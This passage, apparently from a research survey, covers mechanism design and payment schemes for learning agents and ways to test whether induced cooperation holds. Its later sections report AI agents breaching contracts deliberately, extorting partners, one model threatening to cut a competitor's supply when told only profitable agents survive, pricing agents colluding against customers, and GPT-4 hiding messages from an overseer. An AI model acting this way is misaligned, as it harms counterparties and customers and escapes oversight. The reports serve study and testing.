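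The cost is zero exactly when the target is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, as in the service provider example. Mutual cooperation in the dilemma costs 1 per player. The designer can pay each player 1 if both cooperate and promise slightly more than 1 to a lone cooperator. In the three-player public goods game, each player gains 0.5 by keeping its unit, so full contribution costs the designer 1.5. Full contribution also raises the players' total payoff by 1.5, from 3 to 4.5.

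The designer has to see which actions the players choose, and the players have to believe the designer's promises. Even if nobody expects to collect a promised payment of 10, the designer may still need to hold 10 in reserve, because players who doubt they would be paid have no reason to change their behaviour.

Randomised behaviour is harder to implement, since a single action doesn't reveal the probabilities behind it. Monderer and Tennenholtz point out that an administrator who runs programs that users submit can read the probabilities in the code. Otherwise, the designer needs a device that draws the actions and recommends them to the players.

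The formula also assumes that the designer has one target outcome. A designer who would accept any of several outcomes has to find the cheapest promises that keep the players within that set. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly for all large games.

### A principal that learns its contracts

In many jobs, the payer sees the result but not the effort behind it. Ivanov and colleagues study this problem in a game with many steps. At each step, the principal offers a contract that specifies a payment of zero or more for each possible outcome, and the agent then chooses an action. The outcome determines what happens next.

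In one of their examples, effort costs the agent 0.8 and raises the probability of a good outcome from 10% to 90%. A good outcome is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal. If this is the only step, a payment of b for a good outcome means effort raises the agent's expected pay by 0.8b, so the principal has to offer 1 to cover the cost of effort. The principal then expects to keep 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.5, compared with 0.16 if it offers nothing. The agent expects 0.9 in pay, which leaves 0.1 after the cost of effort. If the principal could see the effort, it could pay exactly 0.8 for it and expect to keep 0.6.

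Ivanov and colleagues find contracts for longer games by letting the two sides learn in turn:

1. The principal starts with any set of contracts, such as paying nothing.
2. The agent learns its best response to every contract it might face at each step, assuming that the principal keeps to its current plan afterwards.
3. The principal learns the best contracts given those responses.
4. They repeat the last two steps until the contracts stop changing.

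In a game with T steps, this procedure reaches a subgame perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds of learning. Nothing follows the last step, so the agent's responses and the principal's contracts for that step are both correct after the first round. Both sides can then work out the step before it, and so on back to the start. In games without a last step, the procedure may fail to converge if the principal cannot see the agent's actions.

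Subgame perfection rules out some profitable threats. Suppose the effort problem occurs twice, and the principal threatens to offer no second contract after a bad first outcome. A good first outcome would then be worth an extra 0.1 to the agent, its expected gain from the second contract, so the principal could reduce the first payment from 1 to 0.9. But after a bad outcome, the principal would lose 0.34 by carrying out the threat, so it would offer the second contract anyway.

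Ivanov and colleagues handle larger games by using neural networks to estimate what each action is worth to the agent and to the principal. A linear programme then finds the cheapest contract that makes the agent prefer the recommended action. If an estimation error makes the payment slightly too low, the agent may choose a different action. The principal can guard against this by paying slightly more, which the researchers call nudging. In random games with 1,023 states, a principal without nudging came within about 2% of the best possible payoff, although it recommended the right action in only about 90% of states. The wrong recommendations were probably in states that the agents rarely visited or where little was at stake.

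The main test was the Coin Game, a social dilemma in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps. An agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so their combined reward is highest when each leaves the other's coins alone. The principal weighted the agents' rewards ten times as heavily as its payments, so keeping payments low was a secondary aim.

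During training, the agents reached the same total reward as agents that directly maximised their joint reward, and the payments came to just over 30% of that total. Ivanov and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch under the finished contracts. These agents earned almost as much and followed the recommendations in 80% to 90% of states. A rule that spent the same share of the total but paid a constant proportion did much worse because it paid too much in some states and too little in others.

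The researchers kept the Coin Game manageable by assuming in training that each agent either always follows the recommendations or always ignores them. Training also requires the agents' estimates of the value of their actions, which a designer may not have for agents that belong to someone else. On a smaller grid, the method needed a form of nudging to perform well.

### A planner that anticipates the next learning step

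*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) adjusts the payments while the players are still learning. A planner can reward or punish each player after every round to maximise the players' total reward from the game. Without a limit on spending, it could pay each player an amount equal to the other's reward, so both would want the highest total. In the report's dilemma, this would cost 4 in every round of mutual cooperation.

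To find cheaper payments, the planner differentiates through the players' next learning step, as agents do in LIO. If B cooperates with probability q and has learning rate a, a bonus of c for cooperating raises both the next q and the players' expected total by ac. The planner keeps increasing the bonus until the cost of paying it outweighs this effect.

The cost depends on how often the players cooperate. If a player cooperates with probability q, a bonus of c for cooperating costs cq per round on average, while a fine of c for defecting gives the same incentive and averages c(1 − q). The planner counts both as costs, so it prefers bonuses while cooperation is rare and fines once it is common. In the experiments, it rewarded cooperation at first, then stopped and relied on punishing defection. As defection became rarer, the amount it handed out per round approached zero.

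Baumann and colleagues ran each setting ten times for 4,000 episodes, starting with players that cooperated with probability 0.25. The table gives the average probability of mutual cooperation at the end.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 episodes after switching the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
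| Planner that can only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner that has to estimate the values | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

The Stag Hunt was the only game in which the players kept cooperating after the planner stopped intervening, because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium there. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner may rarely have to punish anyone, but the players return to defection once it can no longer punish them.

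Balanced payments were less reliable in the Stag Hunt, where results varied so much that some runs must have failed almost entirely. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the best way to help in this game is to make mutual defection less attractive and mutual cooperation more attractive, which a planner cannot do by moving reward from one player to the other.

In the last row, the planner had to estimate from play how each policy affected expected rewards, whereas in the other rows it knew this exactly. With estimates, it achieved less in the Prisoner's Dilemma and paid out an average of 3.31 per round instead of 0.77. A planner that can't see policies can infer them from the players' actions, but these experiments did not test that method.

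### Learned taxes

A designer can set a useful tax without knowing how much an agent gains by defecting. A Pigovian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges agents for the harm they cause others. Defecting in the dilemma lowers the other player's reward by 2, so the tax is 2. An ordinary player gains only 1 by defecting, so the tax deters it. If A's reward is ten times larger, A defects and pays the tax. A's defection then gives the higher total reward, so a fine large enough to stop A would lower the total. *LOPT* (2023) proposes learning Pigovian taxes for social dilemmas that last many steps, where the harm is harder to calculate.

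Taxes can also redistribute income. In *The AI Economist* (2020), a planner learns an income tax for a simulated economy in which agents learn to work and earn. Every agent faces the same tax brackets and rates, so the planner can't tailor payments to an individual agent's incentives. Higher taxes can make incomes more equal but discourage work, and agents may change their behaviour to avoid them.

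Training is unstable because the planner and the agents are both learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the researchers made it more stable by letting the agents adapt to random taxes before the planner started to learn alongside them.

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in a later paper of the same name, compared the learned tax with economic theory. In a one-step economy, where theory gives an exact answer, the planner found the same tax. In more complex economies, it achieved higher welfare and a better balance between equality and productivity than the taxes they compared it with. According to the survey, that ranking depends on how the designer defines welfare, and real taxpayers might respond in ways that the programmers did not include in the simulation.

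### Steering learners to an equilibrium

Baumann and colleagues' planner needs to know how the players learn. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, assume only that each player's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret compares what a player earned with what it would have earned by always taking the best single action. After T rounds it is

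R(T) = maxₓ Σ vₜ(x) − Σ vₜ(xₜ)

where xₜ is the player's action in round t, and vₜ(x) is the payoff, including payments, that action x would have brought against what the others did in that round. A player who cooperates for 100 rounds with a constant cooperator in the unpaid dilemma earns 200 but could have earned 300 by defecting, so its regret is 100.

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret R(T)/T approaches zero, whatever the others do. Many standard algorithms achieve this, with total regret growing roughly as √T. In the unpaid dilemma, such learners have to defect in almost every round, because each round of cooperation adds 1 to their regret.

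Steering means paying these learners so that they reach a target equilibrium while the average payment per round falls to zero. Suppose that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that the target is a Nash equilibrium in which each player takes a fixed action. A player who takes its target action then receives

- α if everyone else does the same, where α is a small bonus;
- 1 + α if anyone else does something different.

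A player who takes another action receives nothing. If dᵢ is the probability that player i takes its target action, the expected payment is

pᵢ = dᵢ (α + 1 − Π dⱼ)

where the product is over all the other players.

If the others follow the target, the player can't do better than to follow it too, and the bonus makes following it better than any other action by at least α. If another player deviates, a different action could be better by at most 1, which the larger payment outweighs. Following the target is therefore better by at least α whatever the others do. The larger payment is a k-implementation promise, and the bonus breaks the ties that the promise leaves.

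The bonus also limits how long players can hold out. Each departure from the target adds at least α to a player's regret, so a player can depart in at most a fraction R(T)/(αT) of the rounds. With two players, the average payment to each is therefore at most

α + R(T)/(αT)

A larger bonus α shortens the learning period but costs the designer more afterwards. The bound is lowest when α is the square root of the average regret.

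| Rounds | Regret, if it equals √T | Best α | Largest share of departures | Average payment to a player, at most | Total paid to a player, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.02 | 2 million |

The average payment falls by a factor of ten when the game is 10,000 times longer, but the total still rises, so a payer with a fixed fund has to account for it.

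### Where steering fails

No fixed fund is enough for every game and every no-regret learner. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a game in which two players can coordinate on either a good or a bad equilibrium. To make the bad one unstable in any round, the designer has to offer some player more than 0.5 for leaving it. The players can respond by choosing actions that collect more than 0.5 from the designer, and then return to the bad equilibrium. A fund of B runs out after at most 2B such rounds. The players' regret stays within the permitted limit, yet they never settle on the good equilibrium.

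The average payment can't fall to zero if the target isn't an equilibrium. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) makes this point for games with very large populations, and it also applies to the dilemma. When both players cooperate, each adds 1 to their regret in every round unless the designer pays them at least 1 more for cooperating than for defecting. If payments can't be negative, the designer therefore has to pay about 2 per round for ever, the same as under k-implementation.

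The designer may also be unable to steer players to a target that requires randomising. Suppose two players each get 1 for matching and −1 for failing to match, and the designer wants each to randomise equally between the two actions. The players can match on the same action every round without any regret, and changing that takes payments that don't shrink. The designer can overcome this by privately recommending an action to each player, because following the recommendation is then a fixed action that the designer can reward.

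In a game with several moves, the designer may see only the moves that players actually make, not what they would have done in situations that did not arise. Zhang and colleagues construct a version of the Stag Hunt in which a player sometimes acts alone and sometimes in a sequence with the others. If the designer pays a bonus for choosing the stag when acting alone, the bonus is still due in every round after the group has learned to cooperate. The designer could instead reward a player for choosing the stag just before someone else gives up, but with n players this happens so rarely that the payment has to grow with n. So no fixed cap on payments works for every such game. If the cap may rise slowly with the number of rounds, T, the designer can steer the players again, but the guaranteed bound on the average payment falls only as T^(−1/8), compared with T^(−1/4) in one-move games.

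The theory seems to call for larger payments than are needed in practice. In most of the games Zhang and colleagues tested, a maximum payment of 8 or less was enough to bring a standard no-regret algorithm exactly to the target.

### When the designer doesn't know the payoffs

The payment rule relies on a known equilibrium, which a designer can't calculate without the players' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn those payoffs from the players' responses to payments. Raising the payment for an action until the agent switches to it is unreliable, because a no-regret learner responds to its whole history. If it has done better than any fixed action would have so far, it can behave arbitrarily for a while without exceeding its regret limit.

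Their method sets up a contest in which the designer chooses payments to minimize the agent's reward. Suppose action A is worth 0.7 to the agent and B is worth 0.4, and the designer must split 0.5 in payments between them. If the agent favours A, the designer moves money from A to B. The contest is balanced only when the designer offers 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B, which makes both actions worth 0.8. Over many rounds, the average offers approach these values, and the 0.3 gap between them shows how much more the agent values A.

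With several agents, the designer uses signals to study them one at a time. The method learns only the differences between an agent's actions, which are enough to predict its choices. The number of rounds it needs grows as a power of the number of possible action combinations, so it quickly becomes large.

Zhang, Chen and their co-authors also let the designer keep paying when the result is worth the payments. Suppose a designer values each point of the players' reward in the dilemma at 1.5. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6 to the designer, or 4 after paying each player 1, while mutual defection is worth 3. A designer who starts without knowing the payoffs can approach the best long-run value after payments, and no method can do better against every no-regret learner.

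Later work has relaxed other assumptions:

- In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), the designer first learns about the game, then computes recommendations, and then steers the players towards them. Average payments, departures from the recommendations and the shortfall from the best result all vanish over time.
- *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) combines payments with control over what the players know about the state of the world. It finds that steering still requires constant payments if it has to succeed in every game.
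- In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024), the designer knows the game but has only a list of possible learning rules, and uses the agents' past behaviour to allow for that uncertainty.

A low-regret learner may still be easier to influence than an agent that plans ahead. Suppose a designer raises the bonus for cooperation from 1.1 to 1.6 whenever a player defects. By defecting once, the player loses 0.1 now but gains an extra 0.5 in every later round, which is worth 4.5 with a discount factor of 0.9. *Learning to Lead* (2025) studies agents that plan ahead, have private information and may misreport it to get better terms later. The designer has to make honest reporting worthwhile in each round without knowing the agent's rewards or discount factor.

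### What each method requires

| Method | What the designer must know | What the designer must observe | Spending once the agents comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for cooperating | Largest gain from defecting | Each agent's action | The full bonus in every round |
| Fine for defecting | Largest gain from defecting | Each agent's action | None |
| Pigovian tax | Harm to the other agents | Each harmful action | None |
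| k-implementation | All payoffs | Each agent's action | Each agent's gain from departing alone, or nothing at an equilibrium |
| Learned contracts | The agents' value estimates during training | Outcomes, or joint actions with several agents | Just over 30% of total reward in the Coin Game |
| Planner that anticipates learning | How policies respond to payments | Actions, and policies if possible | Close to zero, but the threat of punishment must remain |
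| Steering | The payoffs, or enough time to learn them, and a limit on regret | Actions, or the path of play | Average falls to zero if the target is an equilibrium |

A designer should first find out whether the target outcome is an equilibrium without payments. If it is, as in the Stag Hunt, temporary payments can be enough for learners like those in Baumann and colleagues' experiments. If it isn't, the designer needs either a permanent source of money or the authority to collect fines.

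The choice between a bonus for cooperating and a fine for defecting also depends on how often agents make mistakes. If each player in the dilemma defects by accident in 5% of rounds, a bonus of 1.1 costs the designer 2.09 per round on average, while a fine of 1.1 takes 0.11 from the players. The designer could balance the payments by returning the fines in equal shares, but each defector would then get half of its own fine back, so the fine would have to exceed 2 to still deter defection.

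## Testing whether the cooperation holds

A payment scheme can raise the total reward throughout training and still collapse when one agent finds a strategy that earns it more. Learners explore only a small part of the strategies available to them, and a language-model agent may not look for loopholes in a rule until asked. A designer can use six tests to look for these weaknesses. It helps in every test to record game rewards and payments separately, because payments from outside the group can raise the agents' returns even as their game rewards fall.

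### Retraining one agent

Freeze the policies and payment rules of every agent but one, and train that agent to maximise its own return after payments. Its gain is

max Jᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

where Jᵢ is agent i's return including payments, πᵢ is its current policy, π₋ᵢ stands for the others' frozen policies, and the maximum is over every policy π′ᵢ the agent could adopt. Repeat this for each agent. The scheme fails if any agent gains more than measurement error can explain.

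This test can expose unstable cooperation but can't prove that cooperation is stable, because a learner may miss the best policy. To make a miss less likely, *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three exploiters with different methods, gives each 50,000 practice episodes and reports the largest gain. Even skilled agents can be very exploitable. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), an exploiter played a seven-player strategy game against agents trained to imitate a strong player and scored at least 42%, compared with an equal share of 14.3%.

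The result depends on how the frozen agents react to defection. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) paired new learners with fixed partners in a game of collecting coins. The learners learned to exploit partners that always cooperated, but learned to cooperate with partners that played a form of tit-for-tat, answering defection with defection. Agents can also pass the test by uniting against any agent that deviates, as *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) warns. In that case, punishment may be sustaining the cooperation, and the payments may be unnecessary.

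If a planner adjusts the payments during play, the designer should also run the test with the planner active, because an agent may learn to defect in order to raise its bonus.

### Retraining groups

The next step is to train pairs and larger groups of agents together while the other agents' policies stay fixed. *MAVIPER* (2022) tests teams this way, fixing one team's policies and training all the other agents jointly against it. If the members of a group can pay one another, they should maximise their total return after payments. Otherwise, the designer must look for a joint policy that benefits each member.

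A scheme that passes the test for single agents can still fail it for pairs. Suppose the multiplier in the three-player public goods game is 1.2, so each contributed unit returns 0.4 to every player. A player who keeps their unit pays a fine of 0.7, but only if both of the others report it. If all three contribute, each gets 1.2. If only one player keeps their unit and the others report it, that player gets 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1. But if two players keep their units and don't report each other, neither is fined and each gets 1.4.

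### Refusing to take part, and the cost of payments

A designer can test participation by having one agent refuse the scheme, retraining all the agents, and comparing the refuser's return with its return when it took part. The test should simulate what would happen after a refusal, because in some schemes a single refusal cancels the payments for everyone, while in others the remaining agents carry on and the refuser benefits from their cooperation.

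This comparison has to cover each agent separately, because the average can be good even when one agent loses out, as Claude did in the public goods game that Tewolde and colleagues ran with contracts.

The designer should also add up the payments at every step to check that they are budget-balanced. A positive sum means that outsiders are paying the agents, and a negative sum means that the agents are losing money to outsiders. The check should include steps in which agents defect or make mistakes, since a rule can balance when everyone cooperates but need outside money when someone doesn't.

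### Replacing the partners

Agents that learn together may cooperate only with partners who share their habits. Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games, tests for this by changing an agent's partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes each test as a combination of a "substrate" and a "background population". The substrate is the map, its objects and its physical rules, and agents may train in it freely. The background population consists of agents that those under test have never met and must join without any further learning. The games have two to sixteen players, and most have about eight. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the agents under test typically also play alongside familiar partners.

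Tests of a payment scheme should include some unfamiliar partners that never pay, some that take payments and defect, and some that cooperate in an unusual way. Du and colleagues point out that an agent has to return cooperation from like-minded partners while resisting exploitation by others. It fails if it keeps rewarding defectors, or if it stops cooperating with strangers who would cooperate in return.

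Even agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate with an unfamiliar partner. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on American rules for letting emergency vehicles pass and another on Indian rules. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training.

Agents can score well on Melting Pot's games without passing this test. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, uses four of the games but leaves out the scenarios with unfamiliar partners. Selection among a fixed set of models, as in CoopEval, doesn't replace the test either, because it introduces no new models.

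### Removing the payments

The final test is to switch off the payments and let the agents keep learning for at least as long as they took to start cooperating. They should also explore as much as they did at first, because an agent that rarely tries anything new may keep cooperating out of habit. In Baumann and colleagues' experiments, agents kept cooperating without payments in the Stag Hunt but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A scheme that fails this test can still be useful, but somebody has to maintain the payments or the threat of fines.

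The table illustrates the tests by applying them to two rules for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The figures are calculated from the payoffs, not measured in an experiment.

| Illustration | A defector pays the other player 2 | A sponsor pays each cooperator 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's return if both cooperate | 2 | 3.1 |
| Return from defecting alone | 1 | 3 |
| Pair's highest total from any other actions | 3, down from 4 | 4.1, down from 6.2 |
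| Return from refusing, if this cancels the rule for both | 1 | 1 |
| Return from refusing, if the rule still applies to the other | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of payments per round if both cooperate | 0 | 2.2 |
| Return from cooperating with a stranger who always defects | 2 | 1.1 |
| Return from defecting alone after payments stop | 3, up from 2 | 3, up from 2 |

The first rule fails if one player can refuse it while the other stays bound. The player who refuses defects without paying, and the other still cooperates, because defecting would leave it with 1 − 2 = −1 instead of 0. The sponsor's rule passes this test by only 0.1, so a small error in estimating returns could reverse the result. Under either rule, the players go back to defecting once the payments stop.

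All these tests need repeating if the scale of the rewards changes, since a payment that was large enough before may no longer be.

### Taking payment without doing the work

A scheme that passes these tests can still reward the wrong behaviour. Hammond and colleagues distinguish conflict, where agents with partly opposed interests miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none, from collusion, where agents cooperate when they shouldn't. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues reported that learned payment methods had not really carried over from simple reinforcement learners to language-model agents. Much of the evidence about language models therefore comes from agents that trade, bargain and set prices without the kind of payment scheme a designer would want to test.

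Payments often depend on a sign that the work was done. In Yang and colleagues' Cleanup experiment, the apple picker ended up paying its partner for firing the cleaning beam and missing. The partner followed a script, so the experiment doesn't show whether a learner would miss on purpose. A designer could find out by training a learning cleaner against the payer, with the payer's policy frozen, and comparing the payments the cleaner receives with the waste it removes.

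Language models do take payment without doing the work they were paid for. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested them on contracts that nobody enforces. A supplier prepares dishes for a customer over 11 weeks, with payment and production in alternate weeks. Three models received 180 ready-made contracts and instructions to maximise their own utility. Their partners were programs, one of which kept to the contract until the other side broke it. The whole experiment consisted of 4,860 games.

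Against that conditional partner, the models broke the contract in many games:

- As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 did so in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. A programmed supplier that tried to comply failed in 3%, because prices and deliveries vary at random.
- As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90% of games, usually by withholding the last payment after it had received all the goods.

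When a customer withholds a payment, the customer gains what the supplier loses, so their total reward doesn't show the breach. Suppliers could also profit from breaches. Claude earned 53.9 on average and GPT-5.6 Sol 54.7, compared with 49.0 for the programmed supplier, but Gemini earned only 40.7.

Breach rates stayed much the same as the contracts became easier to fulfil, so the contracts' difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, 94% of customers' breaches were deliberate, but only 56% of suppliers' were. Better incentives would therefore not prevent all of the suppliers' breaches.

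Sajja and colleagues also tried changing the instructions. The rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when they forbade the models to break a contract first or told them that they would deal with the same partner again. With both instructions, customers' utility fell towards that of the programmed customer, and suppliers earned substantially less than the programmed supplier. The remedy also requires the agent's owner to include the instructions, and the owner may profit by leaving them out.

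A marketplace could fine agents that take money without delivering what they were paid for, but it may not know which agents did so. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) considers a platform that sees only noisy and biased complaints. The paper also points out that a language model responds to the wording of its prompt and may not react to a penalty as a rational seller would. A fine that deters a rational seller in theory therefore still has to be tested on the actual model.

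### Threatening harm for payment

The coco value rewards a player for being able to harm the other, and learning agents may discover that they can earn side payments the same way. To test for this, a designer can disable an agent's harmful action and retrain all the agents. If the others then pay that agent less, and the total game reward doesn't fall, they were probably paying it not to harm them.

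*Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained one network to make offers and another to accept or reject them. At first, the second network accepted almost anything. After about 1,600 rounds of training, it began to choose a conflict outcome in which each network lost 1, and the first network had to offer more. A perfectly rational agent wouldn't carry out such a threat in a single game, but a learner that sometimes does can still change its partner's policy.

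*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found that agents that take account of their partner's learning extort simpler learners into cooperating on unfair terms. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) obtained a similar result by training a new agent against a fixed partner that adapts during each episode. But when two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, so extortion is most dangerous when only one side can do it.

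A language model has also made a threat in a business simulation. *Andon Labs*, an online digest of vending-machine tests, describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that made a competitor dependent on it for stock, then threatened to cut off the supply to dictate the competitor's prices. The model had been told that only the most profitable agents would continue to operate. This single reported case shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

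None of these experiments isolates the effect of side payments on threats. A direct test would compare learners that can be paid not to take a harmful action with learners that can take the same action but cannot be paid.

A surrogate goal is one proposed way to limit the damage from threats. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's agent leaves a market. Bob can make his agent object just as much to the rival burning $100 as to the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

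Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested this on 101 scenarios. Each included an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and the aim was for the agent to give in to both equally often. A simple instruction worked poorly. Two other methods came close to the aim:

- Fine-tuning trains the model to respond to threats of burning money as it would to ordinary ones.
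- A three-step method uses separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as an ordinary threat and respond to the rewritten version.

The three-step method had fewer side effects than fine-tuning. Oesterheld and colleagues tested both on 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat. The model's behaviour changed by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points with the three-step method and about 9 with fine-tuning. With GPT-3.5, however, the three-step method gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 threat scenarios, because the model often refused to rewrite the threat.

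Surrogate goals don't make threats unprofitable, since the agent gives in as often as before. The rival also has to believe that the agent has the new goal before it would threaten that goal instead, and even then it has no positive reason to switch. The experiment measured how agents respond to threats, not whether other agents would make fewer harmful threats.

### Cooperating at the expense of outsiders

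Suppose the two players in the dilemma are firms, and cooperating means keeping prices high. When both firms cooperate, their total payoff rises from 2 to 4, but if customers lose 3, the firms and customers together are 1 worse off. The six tests can't detect this because they leave out the customers. A designer therefore has to list the people the agents affect and record their gains and losses too.

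Pricing software seems to have had this effect in real markets. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, many of which began using adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations.

Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 agents also reach high prices without instructions to collude. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested three remedies. Two sellers set prices for 300 periods and see each other's past prices, but cannot exchange messages. One prompt tells them to avoid actions that undermine profitability, while the other reminds them that a lower price usually sells more.

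Garra measures the result on a scale where 0 is the price in a one-period Nash equilibrium and 1 is the price a monopolist would set for both sellers.

| Remedy | Prompt about protecting profits | Prompt about selling more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Damages deducted for sustained high prices | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Third seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

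Changing the incentives worked better than a warning, but each figure comes from only seven runs of one model. The regulator has to know the competitive price to calculate the damages, and real regulators can only estimate it. The third seller takes customers from the other two and pushes prices below the equilibrium for the new market, so part of its effect is ordinary competition.

Trying to avoid a price war helps keep agents' prices up. Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices than it had originally.

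Collusion also depends on the number and type of sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents charged about 22% more than the equilibrium price, but a patient agent facing a short-sighted one charged only about 10% more. Three patient agents raised prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by 3%. Language models didn't sustain collusion with Q-learners. Adding different types of competitors may therefore reduce collusion, but adding a third seller of the same type can raise prices further.

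*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could exchange messages. Oversight reduced collusion, but pressure to act urgently could sustain it anyway. Sellers who colluded more frequently made less profit, so low profits don't rule out collusion. Reading the agents' messages may not reveal it either. Hammond and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

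Newer models also form cartels. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 fixed prices with others in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. In a later test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, and that it recognised at one point that price-fixing might be illegal but later moved towards similar schemes.

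Customers benefited when those truces broke down. Binding contracts or side payments could have prevented the breakdowns. Garra's sellers could not pay one another, and the vending reports don't separate the effect of payments from that of messages, so these experiments don't test how much side payments would strengthen such cartels.
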